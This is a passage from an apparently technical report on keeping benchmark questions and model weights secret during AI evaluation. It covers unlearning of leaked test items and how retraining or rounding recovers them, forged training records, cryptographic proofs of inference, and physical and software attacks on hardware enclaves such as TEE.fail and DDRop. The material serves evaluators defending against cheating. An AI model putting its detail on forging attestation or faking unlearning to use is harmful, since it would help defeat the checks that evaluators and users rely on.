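Researchers have also tried unlearning on leaked tests. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks in *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026), clean models scored 43.4% and 44.8%, while contaminated models still scored 52.1% and 57.5% after unlearning. Unlearning can also remove too much. In *SALAD* (2025), which covers benchmarks for chip design, several methods cut the measure of remembered material from 65.1% to under 2%, and the researchers considered this excessive. An evaluator wants the score the model would have had without seeing the test, and a model damaged by unlearning can score below that.

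The developer also has to know what to put in the forget set. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions can lead a model to the answer after the original question has been removed. The same problem affects full retraining.

### Whether the knowledge is gone or hidden

A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make the distinction precise with the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the information is really gone, the weights after unlearning should give no clue to which year is correct. Writing θ for the original weights and *Y* for the answer, the condition is that the two share no information:

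I(U(θ); Y) = 0

To test this, they made models unlearn a collection of unrelated facts, trained them again on four fifths of those facts, and tested them on the remaining fifth. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so any improvement on the remaining fifth had to come from knowledge still in the weights. The models, mainly Llama 3 8B, recovered at least 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, with every method tested.

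Retraining can restore forgotten content even when the data comes from outside the forget set. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the earlier performance. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on separate, harmless data. Developers fine-tune their models often, so a company could accidentally restore a model's memory of leaked questions.

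One objection to such experiments is that any model can learn a fact if someone teaches it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore recommends giving the same further training to the unlearned model and to one that never saw the data. The result suggests that the unlearned model retained something only if it relearns the data faster than the other model learns it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made this comparison under conditions that favoured unlearning. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were almost identical, so behavioural tests would have shown nothing wrong with the imitation. Yet when they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the English-only one.

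They also found a remedy, which is to train a new model with random weights on the outputs of an unlearned one. The new model acquired the wanted abilities but mostly not the hidden ones. A version that uses less computing power partly scrambles the old weights instead of starting afresh. It resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computing power and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Needing so few labels may matter more than saving computing power, because a developer can't filter out paraphrases it hasn't found. But these results come from small models and simple tasks, and 60% of the cost of training a leading model is still an enormous sum.

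Other designers try to make the methods that need little compute harder to reverse. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), existing methods mostly change the dominant patterns in a model's internal calculations, which further training easily restores. Its own method changes the minor patterns, and much less knowledge came back. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), one variant stayed close to a model never trained on the forgotten material while the researchers retrained the variant on a tenth of that material. *BLADE* (2026), however, reports that relearning still weakens its new method.

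Some popular tests may also make the methods look more effective than they are. TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, first teaches a model the facts in a short extra stage of training and then has it unlearn them. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts learned this way are easier to remove than facts learned in a model's main training, and questions collected from the web would usually be in the main training data.

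### What rounding brings back

Companies often save memory by *quantization*, which stores each weight with fewer digits. The software rounds a weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ)

If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1 and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, both values round to 0.5 and the change is lost. Most unlearning methods make only small changes, so rounding can undo a large part of the unlearning.

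Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how rounding a model's weights affects unlearning, using news articles and the Harry Potter books. Models trained to forget with methods designed to preserve their other abilities kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. *QUAIL* (2026) also found recovery above 80% in some settings. But the loss of precision has to be severe. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) repeated the test on Llama 2 7B and found that 8-bit models behaved much like the full-precision ones.

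Designers have made more progress against recovery through rounding than against retraining. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at either 8 or 4 bits, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) had mixed results at 4 bits. On a 100-point scale, knowledge of the news articles rose by 9.43 points to 28.80, while knowledge of the books fell by 5.42 points to 25.48. A developer can at least test for this problem by checking the rounded model it will use.

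### Why the final weights prove nothing

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a developer who has unlearned a question perfectly can't prove it with the model's weights, because the same weights can arise with or without the question. They compare a model to a castle built from borrowed Lego bricks. If two friends lent identical bricks, nobody can tell from the castle whose brick is in it.

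Each adjustment to a model's weights during training is an average over a batch of examples, and a different batch can give almost the same average. Thudi and colleagues proved that, with large enough batches, separate datasets can produce training records that match to within any margin of error above zero. For a small model that reads handwritten digits, they found substitute batches whose adjustments matched the originals to within about a millionth. A company that had trained on the question could therefore present a plausible record of training without it.

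Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) reply in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that the known forgeries are easy to detect. Repeating a calculation on different hardware gives slightly different results, but the forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger than those differences. This weakens the practical threat, but the final weights alone still prove nothing, because detecting a forgery requires the full training record.

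Zhang, Chen and colleagues examined the two main kinds of check, in which users either plant recognisable data and look for its effects or repeat the recorded retraining. They found that a dishonest provider could pass both and still keep information from the data it claimed to have removed. A provider using their method can pass even a check that allows no numerical error, so Suliman and colleagues' reply does not rebut their finding.

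Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, asked whether existing methods leave any evidence for the person who requested deletion. They compared how likely the original and the unlearned model each considered a text, averaged over its tokens:

G = average of [log p(original) − log p(unlearned)]

If *G* is clearly higher for the deleted data than for the rest, the provider can cite the difference as evidence. The researchers also tested whether each method made the model forget the data, preserved its other abilities and hid the deletion from outsiders. None of the eleven methods passed all four tests. Three, including negative preference optimization, failed only because they damaged the model's other abilities.

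Tiwary and colleagues then improved the results with a system that widens the gap, drafts each reply with the original model, and rejects drafts that seem to draw on the deleted data. For an evaluator, this defeats the purpose because the provider keeps using the contaminated model. The provider is also the only party that can calculate *G*, since no one else has both models.

### Proving the procedure instead

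Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can prove only which procedure it ran. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this with short cryptographic proofs that anyone can check quickly. The provider first proves that it trained the model on a particular dataset. After a deletion request, it proves that it ran the agreed unlearning procedure and that the deleted record is not in the new dataset. Later proofs cover every update, so the provider can't quietly put the same record back.

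Eisenhofer and colleagues tested their system only on simple models, far smaller than a language model. It also can't stop a provider from adding the same text again under another user's name, a problem they leave for future work. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies similar proofs to retraining and is also designed to resist forged training records.

Even a flawless proof that a company ran an unlearning procedure does not show that the procedure works. If the company used gradient ascent, for example, most of the knowledge may be recoverable, as others have shown. The proof also does not show that the company deleted the old model. *ZK-APEX* (2025), which proves that a device correctly ran an agreed unlearning step, treats secure deletion of the earlier copy as a separate problem that often requires trusted hardware.

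### After a leak

How much the recovery experiments matter depends on who the evaluator is worried about. Members of the public who use a model through an API usually can't retrain it freely or change its numerical precision, so even shallow unlearning may keep dangerous material from them. The model's owner can do both, and may also have the old weights, the original log and a strong incentive to get a good score.

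An evaluator whose questions have leaked should therefore stop using them to score that model, even if the owner offers to make the model unlearn them. Rewording the questions takes less work than writing new ones. Rewording worked on the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, but a stronger model might recognise the idea behind a reworded question.

Asking the owner to unlearn sensitive questions is still worthwhile as a stopgap until it trains its next model from scratch. The evaluator should ask the owner to leave the questions, and any known copies and paraphrases, out of that training. The evaluator would again be relying mostly on the owner's word, because nobody has yet produced a cryptographic proof of training for a model of that size.

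## The view that cryptography should keep the secret unreadable from the start

Unlearning starts after the owner's machines have read a question. The cryptographic view is that they should never be able to read it, so that there is nothing to forget. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 private multiple-choice questions, a company has a private model, and both want to know how many questions the model answers correctly. Three cryptographic tools are relevant to this task, and they differ in which secrets they protect.

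### Secure multi-party computation

In *secure multi-party computation*, several computers calculate a result from inputs that none of them can read in full. They usually split each number into random-looking *shares*. In a toy version that keeps only the last digit of every sum, the evaluator splits the number 7 from a question into 4, which it keeps, and 3, which it sends to the owner. The owner splits a weight of 5 into 6, which it keeps, and 9, which it sends to the evaluator. To add the two numbers, each side adds the shares it holds. The evaluator gets 3 (from 4 + 9) and the owner gets 9 (from 3 + 6). These results add up to 12, which has the same last digit, 2, as 7 + 5.

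Multiplication is harder because each side holds only part of both factors. In a standard method, the two sides begin with shares of two random numbers, *u* and *v*, and of their product, without knowing any of the three. To multiply *a* by *b*, they reveal only *a − u* and *b − v*, which look random, and use the identity:

ab = (a − u)(b − v) + (a − u)v + (b − v)u + uv

Each party can compute its share of the right-hand side on its own. But the parties have to exchange data for every such multiplication, and a language model needs billions of them for each token.

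At the end, the two sides combine only their shares of the score. Both learn the score, the number of questions and the model's general structure. Neither has to trust a chip maker, but both rely on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, usually the one that protects the exchange of the random numbers. Some faster versions spread the shares over three servers and assume that the servers' operators don't pool them. Many also assume that everyone follows the procedure.

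### Computing on encrypted questions

*Homomorphic encryption* allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The test would run as follows:

1. The evaluator encrypts its questions with a key that only it holds.
2. The owner runs the model on the encrypted questions. The weights can stay readable, since they never leave the owner's machines.
3. The owner returns the answers, which are still encrypted.
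4. The evaluator decrypts the answers and grades them.

The owner learns the number of questions and their approximate length. The evaluator learns the answers and the score, and the owner has to trust the evaluator's grading. The evaluator has to trust that the owner ran the right model, because the encryption doesn't show which weights produced the answers.

Most such schemes hide each number using a small random error. Recovering the number without the key means solving a large system of slightly wrong equations. This problem is called *learning with errors*, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it, even with a quantum computer. The errors grow during the calculation, so the owner has to refresh the encrypted numbers from time to time, which is slow. As with an enclave, the encryption has to remain secure for as long as the questions matter.

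### Proving a score

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to model tests. The model's owner first publishes a hash of the weights, which serves as a *commitment* to them. The owner then runs the model on the test and publishes the results with a proof that weights matching the hash produced them. A customer who later doubts that the same model is answering their queries can demand a proof that an answer came from weights matching that hash. The owner can send the answer first and the proof afterward, so the customer doesn't have to wait for the proof to get an answer.

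The outputs themselves may be worth hiding, because a competitor could train a copycat model on them. South and colleagues therefore describe a further proof that combines the individual proofs and reveals only the accuracy. The evaluator would then learn the score, the hash and the general type of model.

However, the owner has to read the questions to make the proof. South and colleagues mainly consider public tests. They also discuss a private benchmark that outsiders know only by its hash, but whoever runs the model still sees the questions. A proof still limits contamination if the owner commits to the weights before receiving the questions, because the owner can't then train that model on them. The owner could train its next model on them, so the evaluator would need new questions each time.

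The proofs used by South and colleagues also depend on a public file generated from secret random numbers. Anyone who knew those numbers could forge proofs. A group usually creates the file together, and it is safe as long as at least one member destroys their part of the secret, but outsiders can't check this act of forgetting. The leading systems of 2026 rely on hash functions instead and need no such file.

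### How fast proofs have become

The largest language model that South and colleagues tested had 250,000 weights. Proving one inference took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte file, though checking the proof took under three seconds. As late as November 2025, *DiFR* called such proofs impractical for production, citing a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token on a model with 7 billion weights.

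Two systems published in November 2026 are far faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system from the company MoonMath.ai. FlashProve's slowdown figure below comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), and the other figures come from *Sable*.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion weights |
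| Hardware | One NVIDIA H100 | One NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 |
| Proving time per token | About 9 milliseconds, in batches | About 23 milliseconds |
| Slowdown compared with running the model | 71–93 times | 41–50 times |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof covers | By default, one next token | The whole reply, including random choices between tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

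The two slowdowns use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. Other recent systems are much slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, on 16 tokens of text using 32 processor threads. According to Solberg, the system in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes about 22 seconds for GPT-2 on an ordinary processor.

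At FlashProve's rate, proving the answers to the 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take about two and a half hours on one H100, even if each question filled the whole 1,024 tokens. Its default proof covers a one-letter answer, which is all these questions require. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. An evaluator that runs a test once could accept a slowdown of fifty times or more, though a company that answers millions of requests an hour couldn't.

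Sable is not zero-knowledge, which matters more when the model is secret because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so he recommends the current version for models whose weights are already public.

### The model that the proof describes

These proofs work with whole numbers, whereas language models normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding can change with the hardware or the order of additions. Both systems therefore prove the output of a whole-number version of the model. Given the same text, the most likely next token differed between FlashProve's version and the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version, the figure was 13.7%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original.

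A difference of 1.4 points would rarely change the conclusion of a knowledge test. It is more worrying in a safety test that looks for rare behaviour, since one different token can change everything the model writes after it. The owner could avoid the discrepancy by serving the whole-number version to its customers. Solberg built software for this. It generated text as fast as a common 8-bit version for a single user and at 79% of that version's speed for 32 users at once, but it processed long prompts more slowly.

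Song tries to prove what the original model did. The provider runs it unchanged and then proves only a random sample of the calculations, allowing for rounding. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, the chance that *k* random checks catch it is:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

If half of the work were wrong, ten checks would miss it about once in a thousand times. Song's default settings use 315 checks because a dishonest provider could keep trying until it got a lucky sample. These settings are meant to catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and they accept a response in which just under half of the calculations or tokens are wrong. An evaluator would want a much stricter limit, since an owner could improve its score by changing a few answers. Song's complete proof is still slow, taking 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights.

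*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives up more certainty for speed. Its proofs take milliseconds, whereas an earlier full proof system took 388 seconds on the same 7-billion-weight model. But the faster proofs cover only one path through the network and include the weights along it, so an owner would reveal part of its secret.

### The gap that remains

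Proofs can now handle open models with hundreds of billions of weights, but not yet the long tasks people use leading models for. Agents may read and write hundreds of thousands of tokens in one task, and proving gets harder with length because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones. Relating tokens in this way already accounts for about half of Sable's work at 16,384 tokens.

Hiding the questions from the owner is much slower. In *PUMA* (2023), Dong and colleagues ran a model with 7 billion weights under multi-party computation, and each token took about five minutes. In *THOR* (2024), Moon and colleagues ran BERT, a model with about 110 million weights, under homomorphic encryption, and each text took roughly ten minutes on one graphics processor. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still describes the overhead of both methods as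 significant, and attributes much of the overhead of multi-party computation to communication.

At PUMA's speed, 1,000 one-token answers would take three and a half days, and a single 10,000-token answer would take 35 days. Even if it were ten times faster, that one long answer would take about three and a half days, from a model far smaller than the leading ones. Cryptography can prove a large model's score on a short test, but a practical double-blind test of a leading model still needs another way to hide the questions.

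### Why software can't prove a deletion

Cryptography also offers little help once a host holds readable data. If the host's software computed a certificate of deletion while erasing a file, a dishonest host could copy the file first, run the software on one copy and keep the other. The certificate would be the same whether or not the host kept a copy, because reading ordinary data doesn't change it. Convincing evidence has to come from something the host can't copy, such as a key locked in a chip, or from checks on the physical memory.

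Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum came close to provable forgetting in *One-Time Programs* (2008). A one-time program runs once, on an input of the user's choice, and reveals only the result. It works as follows:

1. The designer encrypts the program so that running it takes one key for each bit of the input. Every bit has two possible keys, one for 0 and one for 1.
2. The designer stores each pair of keys in a *one-time memory*, a simple device that releases whichever key the user requests and destroys the other.
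3. The user collects the keys for one input and runs the program. A different input would need keys that no longer exist.

In principle, an owner could give an evaluator an encrypted copy of its model. The evaluator could ask one question without showing it to the owner, and would never hold readable weights. But each further question would require a new encrypted copy of the entire model.

Schlegel and Sun regard one-time programs as a formal version of credible forgetting. They note that practical ones need enclaves, and write that quantum mechanics makes such programs possible in theory. But the paper they cite, *Quantum One-Time Programs* by Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila (2013), shows that quantum information alone is not enough for ordinary programs, and its own construction still uses one-time memories.

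Quantum physics makes another kind of proof possible, because no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2020) uses this fact. The sender encodes random bits in quantum particles, secretly choosing between two incompatible encodings for each particle. The bits in one encoding help to hide the message, and those in the other serve as a check. To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle in the way that reads the check bits and reports the results. This measurement destroys the bits that help to hide the message. If the reported check bits are correct, the recipient can no longer read the message, even if it later obtains the decryption key.

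This guarantee depends on physics rather than on a hard mathematical problem, but it covers only a message that the recipient has not yet decrypted. An inspector that has read a question can write it down as ordinary data before deleting the quantum version. The method therefore suits a host that stores encrypted questions. Poremba extended it in 2022 to hosts that compute on encrypted data, but running a language model this way would require a quantum computer far more powerful than today's.

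### The reply from supporters of hardware

Supporters of enclaves reply that enclaves can already run real models. Schlegel and Sun cite measurements showing that NVIDIA's protection adds no more than 7% overhead, while the best proofs require at least forty times as much computation. An enclave can also hide the questions from the owner, which a proof can't do, and it can run the same floating-point model that customers use. Google has already tested one of its own models in an enclave.

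Song objects that attestation only moves the evaluator's trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to attack. Mathematical methods need trustworthy software too. The FlashProve team verified its protocol with a proof checker, but only tested the programs that carry it out.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, accept that rival states would not trust today's chips to evaluate each other's models. They propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, open-source processor. This processor could report a test result without revealing the model, and any attempt to open the case would erase the secrets inside, including the key that signs the reports. The design is still a proposal, and they expect early versions may have to compromise on security and would need occasional physical inspections.

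## How far the hardware can be trusted

Attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs the report. In autumn 2025, university researchers showed that someone with brief access to a server could defeat its enclaves with cheap equipment. Supporters and critics of enclaves accept these results but disagree about whether anyone with a reason to attack an evaluation could reach the machine.

### The attacks of autumn 2025

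Three attacks became public within a month, each using a small device attached to a server's memory. The first, Battering RAM, was developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham and extracted data from protected Intel and AMD servers. KU Leuven says it leaves no trace. The second, WireTap, came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, it took at most 45 minutes to recover the key an Intel machine uses to sign its attestation reports.

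Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older kind of memory. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue then produced TEE.fail, which works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. The table also includes a 2026 attack, DDRop.

| Attack | Made public | Cost of equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Data from enclaves on Intel and AMD servers |
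| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | The signing key of an Intel machine |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Signing keys of fully updated Intel machines, and a program's secret keys from an AMD enclave |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | Protected memory and false attestation reports on Intel machines |

Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but in *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used second-hand parts that a hobbyist could buy. The Intel machines they attacked had the highest trust status, so an evaluator that refused outdated chips would still have accepted them.

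They also ran AI programs on an unprotected graphics processor and passed NVIDIA's attestation by using a report from a different computer. They did not have to break the graphics processor because, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains, NVIDIA's protection relies on the enclave in the main processor. An evaluator could therefore receive valid reports for both chips and still send its questions to a machine that the host can read.

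The weakness exists because the makers of server enclaves gave up some safeguards to protect more memory. Intel's earlier enclaves, on personal computers, protected up to 512 megabytes, too little for almost any current language model, while server enclaves can protect a terabyte. Without those safeguards, identical data produces identical encrypted data, which gives an observer clues, and the processor can't check whether the data it reads is current. Intel has indicated that an update can't fix this in existing chips, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

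AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that its guarantee does not cover physical attacks and that it plans no fix. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *TDXRay*, AMD explains that it also excludes known *side channels*, which are indirect clues such as the pattern in which a program uses memory.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replies that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to withstand. The makers' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for a bank that trusts its cloud company's guards and worries about hackers, but much less reassuring for an evaluator who wants protection from the cloud company itself. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack when the researchers announced it.

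### What changed in 2026

Physical attacks have become cheaper and more powerful. TEE.fail could only observe the memory and had to slow it down, which someone might notice. DDRop runs at full speed and makes the processor accept old data as new. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) report that an attacker can install the attack device in minutes and do the rest through software. Their cost figure of $159 excludes labour and research.

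Researchers used the DDRop attack on Intel's newer enclaves to read a protected virtual machine's memory, then restored its original state so that its attestation still looked normal. They also made their own virtual machine pass as a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that they demonstrated the memory attack only in Intel's default mode. Intel's stronger optional mode does not prevent the false attestation reports.

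Other attacks published in 2026 did not require opening the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret behind the signing keys of an older generation of AMD server chips. In November, researchers at ETH Zurich announced Mior, which lets a host read and change the memory of an AMD enclave and falsify its attestation. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior gave access to the memory in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers tested it on one current chip and think two earlier generations may be vulnerable. A second attack, Skyfall, recovered a disk-encryption key from an AMD enclave, although the researchers had altered its software to make the test easier.

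AMD's guarantee covers a host that tampers with the server's software, so the company is fixing both flaws. It listed the first updates in August and planned to send server makers the rest in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Customers get the updates from the server makers, so some hosts will install them later than others. Intel also fixes flaws of this kind, and in August it announced updates for serious faults in the firmware behind its newer enclaves (Intel, 2026).

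An evaluator can wait for a software fix and then insist on it, but a fix for the physical attacks will probably require new chips. AMD is adding tamper protection to some products (Amir, 2026, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*), but apparently to its Versal chips and not to the server processors that run enclaves.

### Why a stolen signing key is worse than a leaked secret

A thief who steals a chip's signing key can get not only the secrets in one enclave's memory but also secrets that nobody has sent yet. The thief can use the key to sign a false report that an approved program is running in a genuine enclave, even on a computer that has no enclave. An evaluator who checks the report will find a valid signature, the right measurements and a fresh nonce, and will then encrypt its questions for the thief's computer. That computer can be anywhere, and the thief never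 has to return to the server with the stolen key's chip.

The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes what an attacker can do with one key. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data encrypted, and received the master secret that all its machines share. The TEE.fail researchers forged a report with nonsense measurements, and it still passed Intel's standard check at the highest level of trust.

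The model's owner faces the same danger. A thief with a good forgery could get the key to the weights from the key management system in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. A stolen signing key also weakens the limit that Stephenson and colleagues calculated, which compares the penalty for theft with the value of a single secret.

### Who can reach the machine

An ordinary attestation report identifies the chip and its software, but not who has the chip. The forum post gives the example of Google's cloud. Google publishes the firmware for its Intel-based enclaves, so anyone with a suitable server could run that firmware in a basement and produce a report that looks the same as one from Google's cloud. Before 2025 this seemed less important, because people assumed that a genuine chip would protect its keys wherever it was.

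Who hosts the server now matters more than any other detail of the arrangement. The host controls the server's software and decides who enters the building, which is all DDRop requires. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention risks from technicians and contractors, tampering before delivery, and government orders.

If the model's owner is the host, it has both physical access to the hardware and a motive to read the questions. An enclave would still stop a curious engineer who can't get into the server room. A dishonest owner would also have to attack its own hardware deliberately, with help from staff who might report it, whereas an ordinary log could keep the questions by accident. But if the whole company is determined to cheat, the evaluator must still rely on the company's promise.

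If the evaluator is the host, the weights are at risk instead. A small research group might never attempt such an attack, but its offices could be easier for thieves to enter than a large data centre. A government institute may have better guards, but some model owners would worry about the government itself.

A large cloud company's data centre is much harder to enter. The forum post lists armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's, and describes an attack with a physical device as difficult to keep secret there because so many people would have to know. It presents secret government orders as a greater concern. Such orders might require a cloud company to capture data as it enters and leaves the enclave, or a chip maker to hand over keys. The post calls the second possibility speculative, because it depends on Intel and AMD keeping copies of the keys they put into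 their chips. If they do, an enclave offers less protection from governments than its supporters suggest when they say that a host can't disclose what it can't read.

The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on enclave firmware at Google before moving to Apple. She thinks it is a mistake to use enclaves to remove a customer's need to trust the host. In her view, their purpose is to make it too expensive for anyone to force the host to disclose its customers' data.

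### Flaws that need no broken chip

An enclave can also fail because of how a company sets it up. Meta uses enclaves with AMD and NVIDIA chips to run WhatsApp's AI features, such as message summaries, without reading the messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes a pre-launch audit that found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. In four of the cases it explains, users could have received a valid report from a system that did not protect them.

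| What the auditors found | What could have happened | Meta's correction |
|---|---|---|
| The system loaded some settings after taking its measurements | A malicious insider could have added code that logged every message | Strict limits on what the settings may contain |
| The measurements left out the host's description of the hardware | The host could have gained access to protected memory | A start-up program that verifies the description |
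| The system believed the firmware's own statement of its version | Outdated firmware could have passed as updated | A check against AMD's signed certificate |
| The report contained no nonce | After one successful break-in, an attacker could have reused the report indefinitely | A number from the user's connection in every report |

The first two findings show that attestation protects only what it measures. An evaluator could read every line of an approved program and still have its questions leak because of a setting that the program loads later. The evaluator should ask for a list of everything that enters the enclave, including settings and hardware descriptions, and find out how the program checks anything that isn't measured.

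Meta fully resolved 16 of the issues before launch and partly resolved four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all minor, and explained why. Trail of Bits regards the problems as mistakes in one system rather than a flaw in the idea of enclaves, but it expects other developers to make the same mistakes.

An audit can't permanently establish that the hardware can be trusted, either. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, July 2026) reported that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden had found that an attacker could divert a user's connection to a compromised machine after the user had verified a genuine one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the encrypted connection, and none stopped the diversion. Meta's service was among those affected.

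Google's Private AI Compute, which performs similar tasks for phone users, had a more favourable review. Google hired the security company NCC Group, and ten of its consultants spent 100 working days on the review in 2025. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) describe one weakness that might have let an attacker identify a user from the timing of requests, though they judged it hard to exploit. Other weaknesses could have let an attacker overload parts of the system.

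The review did not cover the AMD-based enclave platform underneath the service, or the phone apps that use it. The consultants also had to take some of Google's statements on trust:

- Google said that only three programs handle readable user data. The consultants could not feasibly check whether any other program receives it.
- They lacked the permissions to test for themselves what happens when a program crashes. Google showed them over a shared screen that crashes did not save the contents of memory.
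- They relied on Google's assurance that error messages never contain private data. Google later said that its software removes such data automatically, but it could not rule out bugs.

The most important limitation is that, by design, the user's phone does not check the enclaves' attestation reports. A central Google system checks them and issues a token to each server that passes. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the service protects users well against outsiders and rogue employees, but that Google could still expose users' data if it decided to do so "as a whole organization". They consider this unavoidable, because Google also designs the chips that run the model, and cryptography is far too slow to replace them.

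Protection against rogue employees may be enough for someone summarising text messages, but an evaluator testing one of Google's own models would worry about Google as a company. When the review took place, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, which would make secret software changes easier to detect.

### Which evaluations enclaves can still protect

The most direct response is *neutral hosting*, in which a company that has no use for either secret runs the machine. The evaluator then needs evidence that the enclave is on that company's premises. Microsoft's cloud provides a signed statement of this. Amazon's Nitro system does too, but Nitro does not encrypt memory, so it offers no protection against Amazon staff with physical access. When the forum post appeared, Google signed such statements only for one of its more restricted services.

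Intel has published a standard way for any hosting company to vouch for its own chips, but the tools were not yet available, and AMD had announced nothing similar. The Proof of Cloud project instead sends people to verify that a provider has a particular machine. Chuang and colleagues mention the stricter option of accepting only individual chips known to be in a secure place. Checking each chip is impractical for a worldwide network, but a single evaluation may need only a few machines.

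Neutral hosting would suit most tests of a commercial model with private questions, but a neutral host is hard to find because Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop their own models. This conflict of interest matters less if the model's owner already sells access to the model through the host's cloud, because the weights are already on the host's machines.

*Physical security* can make up for protections the chips lack, provided the guards don't work for someone who wants the secret. It therefore works well against thieves but poorly when the owner hosts its own test. Rival governments would probably not accept each other's guards, or those of a company that either of them could compel. They would need something closer to the sealed chips that Petrie and colleagues propose.

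Another response is to use *chips from several makers*, as Apple does in Google's data centres. This helps if one maker leaks a key or is dishonest. It helps less against a host that attacks the hardware with a physical device, because TEE.fail and DDRop both affect Intel and AMD. Using a main processor from one company and a graphics processor from another also does not always provide two independent checks, as the attack on NVIDIA's attestation showed.

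An evaluator could also run the test separately on several companies' machines and compare the answers. The forum post points out that this makes tampering easier to detect but secrets harder to keep, since they could leak from any of the hosts. This approach therefore suits a test with public questions and published weights, where the only worry is that someone will falsify the score. Splitting the secrets between the hosts with multi-party computation would remove the extra risk but be too slow for a large model.

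The last response is to use *short-lived secrets*, which lose their value before a thief can benefit from them. An ordinary mathematics or programming test could work this way, even on the owner's own machines, if the owner commits to the weights beforehand and the evaluator writes new questions each time and checks that the committed model answered them. Questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks may remain dangerous for years, so they still need a host that the evaluator trusts. The weights of a leading model also need a trusted host, because they are worth stealing for as long as the model is useful.

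## What leaves with the inspector's report

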